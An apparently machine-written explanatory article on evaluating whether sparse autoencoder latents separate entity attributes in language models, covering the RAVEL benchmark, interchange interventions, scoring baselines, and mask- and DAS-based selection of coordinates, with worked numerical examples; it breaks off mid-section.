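# Testing whether sparse autoencoder latents separate the attributes of an entity

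## What does it mean to change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal computations, not just their inputs and outputs. Researchers often look for the part of a language model's internal state that carries a particular piece of information. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its users hope that each entry will stand for one concept. One way to check this is to test the SAE on simple facts about an entity, a thing named in the prompt, such as a city. These facts (the city's country, language and continent) are the entity's attributes.

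Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". An experimenter alters part of the model's internal state at the word "Paris", using values recorded while the model processed a sentence about Tokyo, and runs both prompts again. If the alteration changed only the country, the model now completes the first prompt with "Japan" and the second still with "French". If the second completion also becomes "Japanese", the alteration changed more than the country, and perhaps replaced all of Paris's attributes with Tokyo's.

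*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. The second condition matters as much as the first, because copying everything about Tokyo into the representation of another city would change that city's country, but it would change the other attributes too. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that each prompt asks about one attribute, so an intervention on a different attribute should leave the answer unchanged.

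A model may not represent two attributes separately, a possibility that Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Country and language make the clearest illustration, but they were also one of the pairs that their supervised methods had most trouble separating. A failure to separate them could therefore be due to the model rather than the method.

### Hidden vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, the hidden vector. In Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, the list has 4,096 entries. The hidden vectors in these tests mostly come from the residual stream, a running sum that passes between layers: each layer computes something from the current vector $x$ and adds the result to it,

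$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \text{outputs of layer } l .$$

In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Paris" cannot depend on later words. The prompts "Paris is in the country of" and "Paris is in the continent of" therefore produce the same vector at "Paris". Separating the attributes means finding which parts of that shared vector the model uses to answer each question.

An obvious first guess is that each attribute has its own entries in the hidden vector, with some for country and others for language. *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calls any single entry of a hidden vector a neuron, whether or not a non-linear function precedes the vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) keeps the word for places where the architecture gives single coordinates a special role, which would exclude the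 residual stream. The tests use the broader definition.

The guess usually fails because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and people's names. This can happen for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

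One problem is misalignment. If concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden vectors, as much of this research assumes, those directions need not line up with the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. If we multiply the vectors by an invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate now means something else. For the residual stream, this is true in theory but only roughly true in practice. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates carry more meaning than the theory predicts, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each dimension separately.

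The other reason is superposition, where a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In one of their toy models, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored all five as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Rotating the axes fixes misalignment but not superposition, because two axes can't give each of five features its own axis. This is the argument for a dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions.

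### Interchange interventions

A featurizer is any map from a hidden vector to other coordinates and back. Leaving the vector alone is the trivial case, and its coordinates are the neurons. Turning the axes is another case, and so is passing the vector through an SAE. The experimenter picks some of the new coordinates as the candidate for "country" and tests them with two prompts. The base prompt is the one the model has to answer ("Paris is in the country of"). The source prompt supplies the new values and need not ask anything ("Tokyo is a large city"). The interchange intervention goes like this:

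1. Run the model on the source prompt and record the hidden vector $h_s$ at "Tokyo" at some chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the base prompt as far as the same layer, which gives the hidden vector $h_b$ at "Paris".
3. Pass both vectors through the featurizer $\mathcal{F}$, and overwrite the chosen coordinates of the Paris vector with Tokyo's values.
4. Map the result back, put it in the place of $h_b$, let the model finish, and read its answer.

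With a mask $m$ that is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the patched vector is

$$\hat h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot \mathcal{F}(h_b) + m \odot \mathcal{F}(h_s)\big).$$

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with "People in Paris speak" as the base prompt and the same mask. Methods differ in which featurizer they use and how they choose the mask.

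The values come from a real prompt, rather than being set to zero or to ten times their usual size, because most of the values an experimenter might choose never occur on any input, as Huang and colleagues point out. The model's reaction to such values is poor evidence about what the coordinate does in ordinary use. With a real prompt, the experimenter also doesn't need to know beforehand which number represents Japan, because it can be read from the Tokyo run.

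The protection is only partial, because each patched coordinate has a value that occurs naturally but the combination may never occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a disc. Suppose that all natural vectors of some class lie within distance $r$ of a centre. Combining the first coordinate of a vector at $(r, 0)$ from the centre with the second coordinate of a vector at $(0, r)$ gives a vector at $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$. The paper also measures such departures in real networks, for methods including SAE reconstruction. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate pathways that are inactive on normal inputs, and then the patched model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

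### What a sparse autoencoder computes

SAEs come out of decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount. In the standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns the hidden vector $x$ into a longer list $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat x$:

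$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D f + b_D .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that latent's direction, so $\hat x$ is a sum of directions, each weighted by its activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ to minimise

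$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The squared term is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and so discourages having many latents active at once. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 latents for their 4,096-dimensional vectors.

This loss uses no labels for attributes such as country or language, and an SAE for general use is trained on hidden vectors from large amounts of ordinary text. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, rightly describe the match between latents and interpretable concepts as a hope. Users want latents that each mean one thing and can be changed independently of the rest, and sparsity is a proxy for this.

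As a featurizer, an SAE also has the defect that its reconstruction $\hat x$ generally differs from the original vector $x$. A rotation avoids this because it multiplies $x$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, and multiplying the result by the transpose $Q^\top$ recovers $x$, up to rounding error. For an SAE trained with the loss above, some error is close to inevitable. Suppose $x$ has length 2 and points exactly along one latent's direction, which has length 1. If the latent's activation is $f$, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$. Its minimum is at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$, so the best activation is less than 2 whenever $\lambda$ is above zero.

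The interchange intervention uses the SAE's decoder in place of $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$. Even an intervention that swaps no latents therefore replaces $h_b$ with its reconstruction, which may cause the model to fail to recall a fact. Huang and colleagues state that the SAE is truly invertible only when its reconstruction loss is zero, and that the method becomes less faithful to the model as the loss grows. The size of this effect in practice has to be measured.

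### An example with two neurons

Let the hidden vector have just two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let the model store country and language along the diagonals:

$$a = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}\ \text{(country)}, \qquad b = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}\ \text{(language)} .$$

Paris is at $(a,b) = (2, 1)$ and Tokyo is at $(-2,-1)$. Suppose the rest of the model uses only the signs of $a$ and $b$. A positive $a$ means France and a negative $a$ means Japan, while a positive $b$ means French and a negative $b$ means Japanese. Solving for the neuron values gives $h_1 = (a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $h_2 = (a-b)/\sqrt2$, so Paris has $(3, 1)/\sqrt2$ and Tokyo has $(-3,-1)/\sqrt2$.

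Patching neuron 1 alone changes the vector to $(-3, 1)/\sqrt2$, which gives $a = (-3+1)/2 = -1$ and $b = (-3-1)/2 = -2$. Both attributes have changed sign. The table lists every choice of neurons, and then the two diagonals.

| Set to Tokyo's value | Resulting $(a, b)$ | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1) | France | French |
| neuron 1 | (−1, −2) | Japan | Japanese |
| neuron 2 | (1, 2) | France | French |
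| both neurons | (−2, −1) | Japan | Japanese |
| direction $a$ | (−2, 1) | Japan | French |
| direction $b$ | (2, −1) | France | Japanese |

The model stores the two attributes perfectly separately, but no choice of neurons to patch will change the country and keep the language. Patching along $a$ changes only the country. It sets the neurons to $(-1,-3)/\sqrt2$, so each neuron ends at a value it took in neither run. Both neurons are polysemantic even though there is no superposition, since there are two dimensions for two attributes.

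Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a similar example, a network that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the two inputs (1 for true, 0 for false) by 20 degrees to give the activations of two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and it outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The network is correct on every input. Suppose the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, true". Giving the base the source's value of p should change the answer to "true", but replacing neuron 1's activation with the one from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the answer stays "false". Every such swap works once the experimenter rotates the axes back by 20 degrees. The paper's method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a suitable rotation from interventions whose correct outcomes are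 known.

An SAE has to find the directions without that help. In the two-neuron model, it would need four latents, for France, Japan, French and Japanese, because activations are never negative and so each sign of $a$ and $b$ needs its own latent. In that order, the activations are $(2, 0, 1, 0)$ for Paris and $(0, 2, 0, 1)$ for Tokyo. Replacing Paris's France and Japan activations with Tokyo's gives $(0, 2, 1, 0)$, which decodes to $(a,b) = (-2, 1)$, as desired. The mask has to include both country latents. If it includes only the Japan latent, both country latents have activation 2 and their contributions to $a$ cancel.

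But another dictionary also reconstructs both cities exactly. One of its latents points at Paris and the other at Tokyo, each with activation $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ on its own city and zero on the other. Swapping either latent alone gives the vector $(0,0)$, which has no country and no language, and swapping both gives Tokyo's full vector. This dictionary is useless for the task, but training on these two cities would favour it because its sparsity penalty is $2.24\lambda$ per city, against $3\lambda$ for the dictionary of attributes.

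When there are many more cities than latents, an SAE can't give each city its own latent, and latents shared by several cities become worthwhile. A very wide dictionary loosens that constraint. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input. It could in theory reconstruct every vector perfectly without explaining anything about the model.

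## How does the RAVEL benchmark build and score the test?

The example with two neurons needed only one pair of cities and two attributes, but a real test needs many entities, several attributes for each, and questions the model can answer. Huang and colleagues collected five types of entity for RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models). The last column of the table shows the part they kept for their experiments on Llama2-7B.

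| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Kept for Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800 entities, 90 templates |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 entities, 60 templates |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 entities, 40 templates |
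| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 entities, 40 templates |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 entities, 30 templates |

Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. For Paris, the country is France, the language is French, the latitude is 49, the longitude is 2, the timezone is Europe/Paris, and the continent is Europe. Some attributes are not facts about the world, such as "singular", which is a verb's third-person form ("kicks" for "kick"), and "gender bias", which is the pronoun the model tends to use for a person in a given occupation. The number of possible values varies by attribute. Texture has two (hard and soft), size has four (mm, cm, m and km), continent has six and country has 158, while each of the 986 verbs has its own past tense.

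Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone makes the country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, but a method might confuse them because both are numbers from the same range.

### Attribute prompts and entity prompts

An attribute prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", names an entity and leads the model to state one of its attributes. Some prompts imitate a data file, with a field for the city followed by an empty field for the continent, because the model's training data may have contained such facts in that form. Others begin with one or more solved examples.

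An entity prompt mentions the entity but doesn't ask for any of its attributes. Huang and colleagues took these prompts from Wikipedia. The base prompt is always an attribute prompt, because the experimenter has to be able to score the model's answer. The source prompt can be either kind.

Huang and colleagues' code repository includes an example. The base prompt is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in", and the source prompt is a fragment of a Wikipedia sentence, "in what is now southern Vancouver". The right answer is "Canada" if the intervention targets the country and still "Japan" if it targets any other attribute. The fragment doesn't mention Canada, so a patched model that answers "Canada" must be using something it associates with the name Vancouver.

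In this base prompt, the solved example comes before the entity, so the hidden vector at "Tokyo" may already contain some information about the question, unlike in prompts that name the city first.

### Which facts go into the test

An intervention can't transfer Vancouver's country to Tokyo if the model hasn't learned that Vancouver is in Canada. Huang and colleagues therefore restricted the test to entities and templates for which the model's answers were mostly correct. They kept the entities with the highest accuracy over all templates, and the templates with the highest accuracy over all entities. For latitude and longitude, they accepted answers within 2 degrees of the true value. For open-ended attributes, such as a verb's definition, they checked by hand whether the answers were sensible.

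The filter removes whole entities and templates rather than individual facts, so some wrong answers remain. Llama2-7B's average accuracy on the filtered prompts ranges from 94.3% for both laureates and objects to 97.1% for cities.

The filter also limits the results to the entities that each model answers questions about most accurately, so scores for different models come from different questions. Chaudhary and Geiger had only 40 cities left for GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, even though they put five solved examples in each prompt when they tested which facts it got right. They had also dropped every city whose name takes more than one token. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to Llama-3.1-8B. In that test, the base and source prompts share a template and differ only in the city.

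### Unseen entities and unseen templates

A method could do well by memorising its training examples, so RAVEL has two settings that test generalisation. In the Entity setting, Huang and colleagues randomly divided the entities into 50% for training, 25% for development (choosing, for example, how many coordinates to patch) and 25% for the final test. All three parts use the same templates. In the Context setting, they divided the templates for each attribute in the same proportions and used the same entities throughout. A method that learned its country coordinates from Paris and Tokyo might have to apply them to Lima in the Entity setting, or to a new way of asking about Paris in the Context setting.

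In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read each attribute from the hidden vector at layer 7, and the results show how different the two settings are. With unseen templates, nearly every classifier was perfect. With unseen entities, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 8% for a laureate's award year and 0% for a verb's past tense. The last figure is unsurprising, because a classifier can't predict a past tense that was never among its training labels. An interchange intervention needs no label, because it copies the value from the source run. But the coordinates it copies must carry the past tense of verbs in general, including verbs that weren't used to choose them.

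### The three scores

Each test item consists of a base prompt, a source prompt, a target attribute and an intended answer. In an example from *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the base prompt asks which field Albert Einstein studied, and the source prompt mentions Marie Curie. The intended answer changes to "chemistry" if the target attribute is the field of study, but remains "physics" if the target is the birth year.

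Let $A$ be the target attribute, $E$ the base entity and $E'$ the source entity, and write $A_E$ for the value of $A$ for $E$. Let $x_A$ be a base prompt that asks for attribute $A$ of $E$, and let $\mathrm{ans}(x_A, x')$ be the model's answer after the experimenter patches the coordinates chosen for $A$ with their values from the source prompt $x'$. The Cause score is the share of interventions that give the target attribute the source entity's value:

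$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{ans}(x_A, x') = A_{E'}\big].$$

The Isolation score uses the same coordinates but asks about the other attributes $B$. It is the share of answers that keep the base entity's value, calculated for each attribute and then averaged over them. With $n$ attributes in all,

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\mathrm{ans}(x_B, x') = B_E\big].$$

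The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A) + \mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Here are invented results for an intervention that targets the country, in a test with three attributes. Paris and Tokyo each serve as the source when the other is the base.

| Base entity | Prompt asks for | Intended answer | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
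| Paris | country | Japan | Japan | yes |
| Tokyo | country | France | Japan | no |
| Paris | continent | Europe | Asia | no |
| Tokyo | continent | Asia | Asia | yes |
| Paris | language | French | French | yes |
| Tokyo | language | Japanese | Japanese | yes |

One of the two country answers is correct, so Cause is 0.5. One of the two continent answers and both language answers are correct, so Isolation is $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$. The Disentangle score is $(0.5 + 0.75)/2 = 0.625$. The formula gives the target attribute half of the total weight, however many other attributes there are, so the score differs from the fraction of answers that are correct, which is four of six, or 0.67. A city has six attributes, so each of the five non-target attributes has a weight of 0.1.

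Only the intended answer counts. If the patched model places Paris in Germany when the intended answer was another country, the intervention fails on Cause even though it changed the country. An intervention that damages the hidden vector so badly that the model answers nonsense would score zero on everything.

Huang and colleagues average the Disentangle scores over the attributes of an entity type, and then over the five types, to get one number for each method. Karvonen and colleagues also average a Cause and an Isolation score in their adaptation of the test.

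### What an intervention can score without separating anything

Suppose the experimenter patches nothing. If the model knows all the facts, every answer keeps the base entity's value and Isolation is 1. Cause is 0 if the base and source entities always have different values for the target attribute. If they agree in a share $s$ of the pairs, the unchanged answer happens to be the intended one in those pairs, so Cause is $s$ and

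$$\mathrm{Disentangle}_{\text{nothing}} = \frac{1+s}{2}.$$

Now suppose the experimenter replaces the whole hidden vector with the one from the source run, and that this transfers every attribute perfectly. Cause is 1. An answer about another attribute is correct only when the two entities happen to agree on it. If $t$ is the average share of such pairs over the other attributes,

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}_{\text{whole}} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

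When source and base differ on every attribute, $s$ and $t$ are zero and both interventions score 0.5, as does any random mixture of them. For example, swapping the whole vector in 70% of cases and doing nothing in the rest gives a Cause of 0.7 and an Isolation of 0.3, which average 0.5. Mueller and colleagues balance their version of the test in a similar way, with half of the base prompts asking about the target attribute, and say this balance is why the full swap fails there.

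In the earlier example with two neurons, every choice of neurons scores 0.5 when country is the target, and only the diagonal direction for country scores 1. The useful part of the Disentangle scale therefore runs from about 0.5 to 1, and a method that scores 0.6 has covered a fifth of it. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a method is halfway to separating the attributes.

Doing nothing scores higher if the two entities in many pairs have the same value. For entities paired at random, $s$ is the sum of the squared shares of each value, which is at least $1/k$ when there are $k$ values. Doing nothing would then score at least 0.58 for continent, 0.63 for an object's size and 0.75 for its texture.

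Huang and colleagues seem to have avoided this by testing pairs that differ on the target. One of their learned masks for raw neurons, trained to change an object's size, had an Isolation score of 98.0% and a Cause score of 2.0%, so it did almost nothing. With random pairing, at least about a quarter of the pairs would have shared a size, and those pairs would have counted as successes.

In Huang and colleagues' results, leaving the model alone should score slightly below 50%, because the model's own errors count against Isolation. Half of the model's average accuracy over the five entity types is 47.7%, which gives an estimate of that baseline. The SAE they tested scored about the same, averaging 48.6% on unseen entities and 46.8% on unseen templates.

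Swapping the whole vector scored only 40.5% and 39.5%, below its ideal value, so the swap can't have transferred every attribute reliably. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues patched only the last token of the entity's name, which is "nna" for "Vienna" in the examples from Sun and colleagues. Earlier tokens can also contain information about the entity, which Huang and colleagues name as a limitation.

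An intervention that changes nothing scores much higher in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, which covers only country and continent, than in the original benchmark. Their 1,600 interventions per target match the number of ordered pairs of 40 cities, counting each city paired with itself, so many pairs probably share a continent. At layer 1, a mask meant to change the continent patched 12% of the neurons. The country then stayed correct 97% of the time and the continent took the intended value 48% of the time, for a Disentangle score of 72%. If just under half of the pairs shared a continent, doing nothing would score about the same. Chaudhary and Geiger plot the score of an empty intervention as a dotted line. Without it, a reader might think 72% in their test is as good as 72% in the original benchmark.

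A flexible enough intervention could score 1 without separating the attributes, by detecting what the base prompt asks for and swapping the whole vector only when the question is about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues had to consider this kind of trivial solution because their method uses a second network that takes both prompts as input before selecting what to patch, so they mask the base prompt. A fixed set of coordinates leaves much less room for this solution, since the experimenter patches the same ones whatever the question is.

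### Why a perfect score may be out of reach

RAVEL requires a patched model that places Paris in Japan to keep answering "Europe" when prompted for the continent, even though a Paris in Japan would be in Asia. This is reasonable for a test of how a model stores its knowledge, because the model may have learned "Paris, France" and "Paris, Europe" as separate facts, in which case either can be changed alone. Benchmarks for editing a model's knowledge have a different purpose. Huang and colleagues mention two, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which take into account what follows from a changed fact.

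But a model might instead store only the country at the layer being tested and work out the continent from it in later layers. Then no method could change the country at that layer and keep the continent, unless both countries are on the same continent. If base and source are always on different continents, the best possible result for country is a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of 4/5, since the other four attributes can still be preserved. The highest possible Disentangle score is then 0.9, or 0.8 if the model also derives the language from the country. In a test that covers only country and continent, it would be 0.5, the same as for doing nothing. The highest possible score therefore depends on which attributes the test includes, even for the same model.

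The dataset labels a city's continent according to its country, even when the city itself is on a different continent. Amursk, a city in the far east of Russia, has the timezone Asia/Vladivostok but the continent Europe. The filter should remove many such cases, because a model that places Amursk in Asia is marked wrong.

Two attributes may also be hard to separate because the model represents them together, even though neither entails the other. This could happen if they nearly always occur together in its training text. Huang and colleagues treat evidence that two attributes can't be separated as a finding about how the model organises its knowledge. They also argue that, among methods that are faithful to the model, the one that separates attributes more is better. This argument works for comparing methods, since any limit set by the model applies to every method tested on the same hidden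 vectors, but it doesn't show how much of a low score is due to the method.

Showing that the model itself entangles two attributes takes more than one method's failure to separate them. Huang and colleagues point out that the same pairs of attributes were hard to separate with all five of their supervised methods, which had different training objectives. This is decent evidence that the model entangles those pairs, but all five methods select either raw neurons or linear subspaces, and a model could separate two attributes in a way that neither can capture.

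## How are latents selected, and what are they compared with?

An SAE's latents come without labels, so nobody knows which of the thousands, if any, encode the country a city is in. The experimenter must choose which latents to patch, and a poor choice can lower the score even if the latents are good. Huang and colleagues chose them using a classifier that predicts the attribute from the latents. In later tests, experimenters train a mask on the interventions themselves and apply the same procedure to raw neurons for comparison.

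### Choosing latents with a classifier

For each attribute, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations $f$ of all the latents. A classifier of this kind computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible value, such as "France" or "Japan", and picks the value with the highest sum. With the weights in a matrix $\Theta$, training minimises

$$\sum_{x}\ell\big(\Theta f(x),\,A_{E_x}\big)+\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert_1 ,$$

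where $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $A_{E_x}$ is the correct value for the entity in prompt $x$. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. Huang and colleagues kept the latents with weights above a small threshold and patched those. A stronger penalty leaves fewer latents, and the best strength varied between attributes.

This method takes little compute, because training the classifier doesn't require running the rest of the language model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interventions of this kind, calls it a simple baseline. The method's weakness is that a latent can predict an attribute without affecting the model's answer.

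This selection method can also miss latents that have an effect. The attribute dictionary from the two-neuron example has latents for France, Japan, French and Japanese, with activations $(2,0,1,0)$ for Paris and $(0,2,0,1)$ for Tokyo. A classifier can separate the two countries equally well, and with the same penalty, using a weight of 1 on the France latent or weights of ½ on France and −½ on Japan. If training ends with the France latent alone, swapping its value in Paris for its value in Tokyo leaves both country latents at zero, so neither country is indicated. The French latent predicts the country just as reliably as the France latent, and the penalty disfavours it only because its smaller activation requires a larger weight.

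*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives some idea of how much prediction and influence diverge, though its prompts are about deception rather than attributes. It ranks SAE latents in two ways, by how strongly each latent's direction contributes to a linear classifier and by the model's gradients. Near the top, the two rankings overlap 10 to 100 times more than expected by chance. But for the top 10 of 16,384 latents, chance overlap is only 0.06%, so even a hundredfold excess would mean that the lists share about 6% of their entries.

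### Choosing latents with a mask

A binary mask is trained on the model's answers after patching, which are also what the benchmark scores. Every coordinate $i$ gets a learnable number $\theta_i$, and a sigmoid function turns this into a switch between 0 (keep the base value) and 1 (take the source value):

$$m_i=\sigma(\theta_i/T),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad f_i=(1-m_i)\,f_{b,i}+m_i\,f_{s,i}.$$

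Here $f_b$ and $f_s$ are the activations in the base and source runs. At a high temperature $T$, a switch can be partly on, so a small change in $\theta_i$ has a small effect on the model's answer and gradient descent can work. The experimenter lowers $T$ during training, which pushes the switches towards 0 or 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\log P(\text{intended answer})+\lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the patched model gives the intended answer a high probability. The second discourages patching many coordinates. Training changes only the $\theta_i$, not the language model's weights. Papers abbreviate the method to DBM and expand the D as "differential", "differentiable" or "desiderata-based".

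Huang and colleagues print the penalty with $\theta_i$ in place of $m_i$. As printed, it would pull every switch towards half on, because $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The version above puts the penalty on the switches, which matches their stated aim of a sparse mask.

As an example of one update, we use the France, Japan and French latents and patch their values for Tokyo into a prompt about which country Paris is in. The activations are $(2,0,1)$ in the base run and $(0,2,0)$ in the source run. We assume the model answers "Japan" with probability $\sigma(f_2-f_1)$, and we set $\lambda=0.1$ and $T=1$. Every $\theta_i$ starts at 0.

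1. All three switches are at 0.5, so the patched activations are $(1,1,0.5)$. The probability of "Japan" is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.69.
2. A small increase in $m_1$ or $m_2$ raises $f_2-f_1$ by twice as much, while $m_3$ has no effect on it. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to $f_2-f_1$ is −0.5, and the slope of each switch with respect to its $\theta_i$ is 0.25. Multiplying these gives a gradient of $(-0.25,-0.25,0)$.
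3. The penalty adds $0.1\times0.25=0.025$ to each entry, for a total of $(-0.225,-0.225,0.025)$.
4. A gradient step of size 4 moves $\theta$ to $(0.9,0.9,-0.1)$ and the switches to $(0.71,0.71,0.48)$.

The probability of "Japan" is now 0.70. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 would then make the switches 1, 1 and 0 to four decimal places. The mask includes both country latents, whereas nothing in the classifier's training favored including both.

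The mask has a causal meaning only because of its training objective. *Decodability is Not Causality* also trains a sigmoid mask over SAE latents, but it does so to reproduce the output of a linear classifier, without intervening on the model. That kind of mask finds the latents the classifier relies on, which may not be the ones the model uses.

Training on interventions is slower because every step runs the language model and computes gradients through it. Huang and colleagues report about 35 seconds per 1,000 examples on one graphics card. They lowered the temperature from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$, and the best penalty weight was around 0.001. Mueller and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.01 and used no penalty. Without a penalty, a latent that is inactive for every training city receives no gradient, so its switch keeps its starting value. If the latent becomes active for a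 new city, whether the experimenter patches it depends on that starting value and not on what the latent represents.

### Masking latents and neurons alike

In the original RAVEL experiments, Huang and colleagues used masks only on raw neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger also trained them on SAE latents, and Mueller and colleagues trained them on latents, neurons and principal components. When the selection step is the same, a difference in score is better evidence about the featurizers, although masks may still be easier to train in some coordinates than in others.

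An SAE's reconstruction error complicates the comparison, because even an empty mask replaces the base vector with an imperfect copy. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by adding the base vector's reconstruction error back after patching. If $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $S$ is the set of selected latents, the result is

$$\hat h=h_b+\sum_{i\in S}\,(f_{s,i}-f_{b,i})\,v_i .$$

If $S$ is empty, the vector doesn't change. But even if $S$ includes every latent, the result isn't the source vector, because it keeps the error from the base run. No mask can therefore change any information about Paris's country that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Masking every neuron, by contrast, transfers the whole vector.

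### Learning the directions as well

A mask can only choose among the coordinates it is given. DAS also learns the coordinates, by rotating the hidden vector until the information it is looking for lies in a few of them. With a hidden vector of $d$ dimensions, an orthogonal $d\times d$ matrix $Q$ and a chosen number $k$, training goes like this:

1. Start with random directions in the columns of $Q$.
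2. Take the hidden vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ from a base and a source run, and compute their new coordinates $Q^\top h_b$ and $Q^\top h_s$.
3. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Multiply by $Q$ to return to the original coordinates, and let the model finish its answer.
5. Compute the cross-entropy on the intended answer, adjust $Q$ to reduce it, and repeat with other pairs of prompts.

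It makes no difference that the method always overwrites the first $k$ coordinates, because training can rotate any direction into those places.

The full matrix is large. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, count 16.8 million parameters for a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors. But only the $k$ patched directions affect the result, so Huang and colleagues learn just those, as the rows of a $k\times d$ matrix $W$. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The patched vector is

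$$\hat h=(I-W^\top W)\,h_b+W^\top W\,h_s=h_b+W^\top W\,(h_s-h_b).$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of $W$ and removes the rest. With $k=128$, $W$ has about 524,000 entries instead of 16.8 million. Rotating the rows within their subspace leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so DAS finds a subspace but, unlike an SAE, is not designed to give each direction in it a meaning.

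The experimenter still has to choose $k$. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 and kept the best on the development set, which was usually 512 or 2,048. Mueller and colleagues patched an eighth of the dimensions in their RAVEL task. Boundless DAS, a variant from Wu and colleagues, learns the subspace's size during training, using sigmoid boundaries that sharpen as the temperature falls. Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask and the rotation together, which also determines the size. A learned subspace isn't necessarily small, since their country mask patched 76% of the rotated coordinates at layer 1 of GPT-2 small.

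The number of patched dimensions affects the results of every method. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, patching about 50% of the dimensions instead of about 1% generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Isolation score.

### Training to leave the other attributes alone

The original DAS loss rewards only a change in the target attribute, so the learned direction can change other attributes too. In the two-neuron example, Paris has the country and language coordinates $(a,b)=(2,1)$ and Tokyo has $(-2,-1)$. Suppose the model becomes more confident in "Japan" as $a$ becomes more negative, and DAS learns a single direction from these two cities. Because Tokyo is exactly opposite Paris, patching along any direction reflects Paris to a point at the same distance $\sqrt5$ from the origin. The most negative $a$ it can reach is $-\sqrt5\approx-2.24$, at the point $(-2.24,0)$. Patching along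 the country direction gives $(-2,1)$, which has a slightly higher loss. DAS therefore learns a direction tilted 13 degrees from the country axis towards the language axis, and patching along it erases Paris's language by changing $b$ from 1 to 0.

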